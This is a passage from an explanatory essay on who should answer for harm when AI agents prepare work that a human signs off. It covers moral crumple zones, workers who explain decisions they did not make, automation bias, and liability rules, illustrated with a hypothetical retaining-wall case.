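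Together they suggest that a signatory may feel less responsible while others hold her more responsible. If an agent prepares the retaining wall's package so late that Ana can only approve it or miss the city's deadline, she may feel that the decision was never hers and check less carefully. The neighbour, who sees an engineer's seal and doesn't know about the deadline, may hold her more responsible than if a junior engineer had done the calculations. No experiment has yet tested both effects in the same case, with an overseer who has no real choice and an observer who can't see that.

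### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this danger in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the panel did not show the valve's actual position. Ana is in a similar position if her screen shows "calculations complete" but not which soil figure the agent used.

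Sometimes the person in the crumple zone has also done something wrong. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking away from the road and streaming a television show on her phone. They also found that the software had failed to identify Herzberg correctly and that Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She deserved some of the blame, but having an obvious person to charge made it easy to overlook the company's decisions.

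Current advice to managers also reflects the tension between naming a person and blaming the right one. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether they agreed with the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), 72 percent of the 29 respondents agreed. The panel's organisers recommended that companies name a human who is accountable for every decision, but also govern the whole system, including the developers who built it and the company that uses it.

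The vote only weakly supports having a single signatory. The panellists were judging whether companies should treat agents as decision makers, and someone could reject that idea and still think naming an employee is unfair. One panellist, the software executive Amit Shah, said that calling an agent autonomous enables "blame laundering". As SmarterArticles points out, a company can also launder blame by naming an employee who had little control. Putting a name on a form is much easier for a company than working out how five organisations contributed to a failure.

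### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, found people already working in this position. They interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems in healthcare, finance and management, and distinguished three roles for the AI:

- **Assistant.** A radiologist's software marks possible problems on a scan. The radiologist makes the decision and answers for it.
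- **Arbiter.** A bank's software approves or rejects a loan. A bank employee has to explain the decision to the customer.
- **Manager.** Software assigns shifts or recommends whom to hire. Staff can depart from its output, but they have to justify doing so.

Lee and colleagues call the bank employees "explainers-of-record". One employee said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Others described bankruptcies that followed medical problems or natural disasters. They thought the software had missed what mattered in these cases, but they had little means of giving it that feedback. Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers still answer for outcomes that the AI now decides.

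In management, the workers formally kept their authority but found it hard to use. A recruiting director said that once the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model the same effect mathematically, treating a recommendation as a default that people are penalized for departing from. Their examples include a judge who is reluctant to overrule a high-risk score. If Ana approves a package and the wall leans, she can say she followed the system, but if she refuses a package that turns out to be sound, she alone is to blame for the delay.

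Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are. Each role also came from a different industry, so some of the contrast may come from differences between hospitals and banks rather than between kinds of AI. But the interviews are good evidence that a worker can be responsible on paper and have no useful power. A firm could easily turn Ana from a user of an assistant into an explainer-of-record by shortening her reviews, without changing her title or seal.

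### Matching liability to control

One reply to Elish is to keep a responsible party but choose the one who actually had control. SmarterArticles describes a Harvard proposal that borrows from medieval English law, which had different rules for dogs, foxes and wolves. The proposal would sort AI agents in a similar way, so that liability falls on whoever controls them.

Britain has passed a law on this principle for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving system is in control. The company behind the system is responsible instead. The person must still take over when the system issues a valid request, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to supervise a car that was not yet safe enough to drive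 unsupervised.

The rule is easier to apply to a car than to a team of agents. The car records whether the system was driving, and only one party drives at a time. Three parties shared control over Ana's wall. She chose the agents and could refuse the package, the firm set the deadline, and the developer determined how the software read soil reports. A court would have to decide how much control each of them had over the wrong angle. The logs would help by showing who could have changed the angle and when.

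Matching liability to control also gives companies a bad incentive if only formal control counts. A developer could add a "confirm" button to every step and claim that the user controlled everything. Ana would then carry more liability, but approval fatigue would soon make her power to confirm each step useless. Courts should ask whether a competent person in her position could have noticed the error and stopped it in the time available.

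### A real power to refuse

Another reply is to keep Ana responsible but give her enough power to make that fair. The drone experiment shows that a "reject" button isn't enough. She also needs an acceptable alternative when she refuses. The firm could schedule time for a second design, or the city could extend a deadline while an engineer investigates a suspected error.

The firm should also make refusing no harder than approving. If Ana has to write a paragraph to refuse but can approve with a click, she will learn to approve. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference. For an approval, she could give the soil figure she checked.

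A firm can get around a refusal by sending the package to someone more willing to sign. If Carla signs what Ana rejected, the city sees one valid seal and no sign of a dispute. The record should therefore keep Ana's refusal attached to the package, and Carla should have to see it before she signs. This would take almost no extra work, and an investigator could see that somebody had warned the firm.

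People with the power to refuse may still not use it. In an experiment Dell'Acqua reports in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 job applications, some of them with recommendations from an AI. Those with a better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one. They spent less time on the applications and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. They kept their authority to refuse but stopped exercising it because the AI was usually right.

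This is a problem for the idea of a powerful signatory, and it is likely to get worse as agents improve, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Giving Ana more power will not change that, so she needs tasks she can't do without looking, such as entering the friction angle in a blank field.

### Keeping employers and developers liable

Ana probably can't afford to repair the neighbour's garden, and she can't fix the software that misread the report. Most proposals therefore keep her employer and the developer liable alongside her. In many legal systems, employers already pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work. California's AB 316 stops companies from blaming the AI's autonomy. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules on defective products will explicitly cover software, including AI. If several companies are liable for the same damage, these rules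 let the injured person claim the full amount from any of them.

By Naumov and Tao's definition, this may bring back the diffusion that a single signatory was supposed to stop, because more than one party could have prevented the harm. But liability law can protect the neighbour from the effects. Suppose the repairs cost $80,000 and a court finds Ana 25 percent at fault, her firm 50 percent and the developer 25 percent.

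- **Several liability:** each pays only its own share. If the firm has gone bankrupt, the neighbour receives $40,000 and bears the rest.
- **Joint and several liability:** the neighbour can collect all $80,000 from the developer, which can then try to recover the others' shares.

Under joint and several liability, each party is liable to the neighbour for the full damages. If diffusion means spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody is liable in full, this rule prevents it, at least for money. The rule can be harsh on a rich company that was only slightly at fault, so many US states have restricted it.

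Sharing the cost may still make each party less careful. Suppose checking the soil figures properly takes $1,500 of Ana's time and reduces the chance of an $80,000 loss by five percentage points. The check is worth

0.05 × $80,000 = $4,000

so somebody should do it. If Ana would bear the whole loss, she has a good reason to check. If she expects to pay only a quarter of it, she saves $1,000 by checking and loses $1,500, so a purely selfish Ana would skip it.

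The result changes if the law makes people pay only when they have been careless. If the firm and the developer have done their jobs properly, Ana is the only one at fault and faces the full $80,000, which makes the check worthwhile again. Her incentive is weak only if she expects the others to be careless too. Shared liability can therefore work well if each party has a clear duty, and badly if all of them have the same vague duty to "ensure safety".

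Explanations can't be pooled the way money can. A court can add up three payments, but if Ana says she thought Ben had checked the angle, and Ben says he thought Ana had, the neighbour still doesn't know who should have checked it. Something like this happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, where the firms paid and the court penalised no individual lawyer. A licensing board needs to know which person should have compared 38 with 28.

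It is better to name one person for each duty than one person for everything. For Ana's project, the list might look like this:

| Duty | Who answers for it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the design figures with the soil report | Ana | Correct the figures or refuse to seal the drawings |
| Give her enough time to do so | Ben, who sets her workload | Assign fewer packages or move a deadline |
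| Test how the software reads soil reports | A named manager at the developer | Delay a release or warn customers |
| Pay the neighbour | The firm and the developer, jointly | Buy insurance and hold reserves |

Each person on this list controls the thing they answer for, so none of them takes the blame for something they couldn't control. If the wall leans, the board can suspend Ana's licence for failing to check the angle, however a court divides the cost. Ben still has to answer questions about her workload, even though her seal is on the work.

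Braham and van Hees, whose work Jiang and Naumov describe, call this arrangement "fragmentation", meaning that different parties are responsible for different aspects of an outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that, for a certain kind of group decision, only a dictatorship avoids both fragmentation and gaps, where nobody is responsible for an outcome. If the same holds for agent systems, designers who don't want to make one person responsible for everything have to accept some fragmentation or some gaps, and fragmentation is the better choice.

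Its weakness is that whoever writes the list can leave duties off it. For example, nobody might have the duty to check that the soil data agent bought a report for the right plot of land. Making Ana answer for every forgotten duty would make her a crumple zone again. The firm should answer for them, because it decided how to divide the work and is best placed to notice what is missing.
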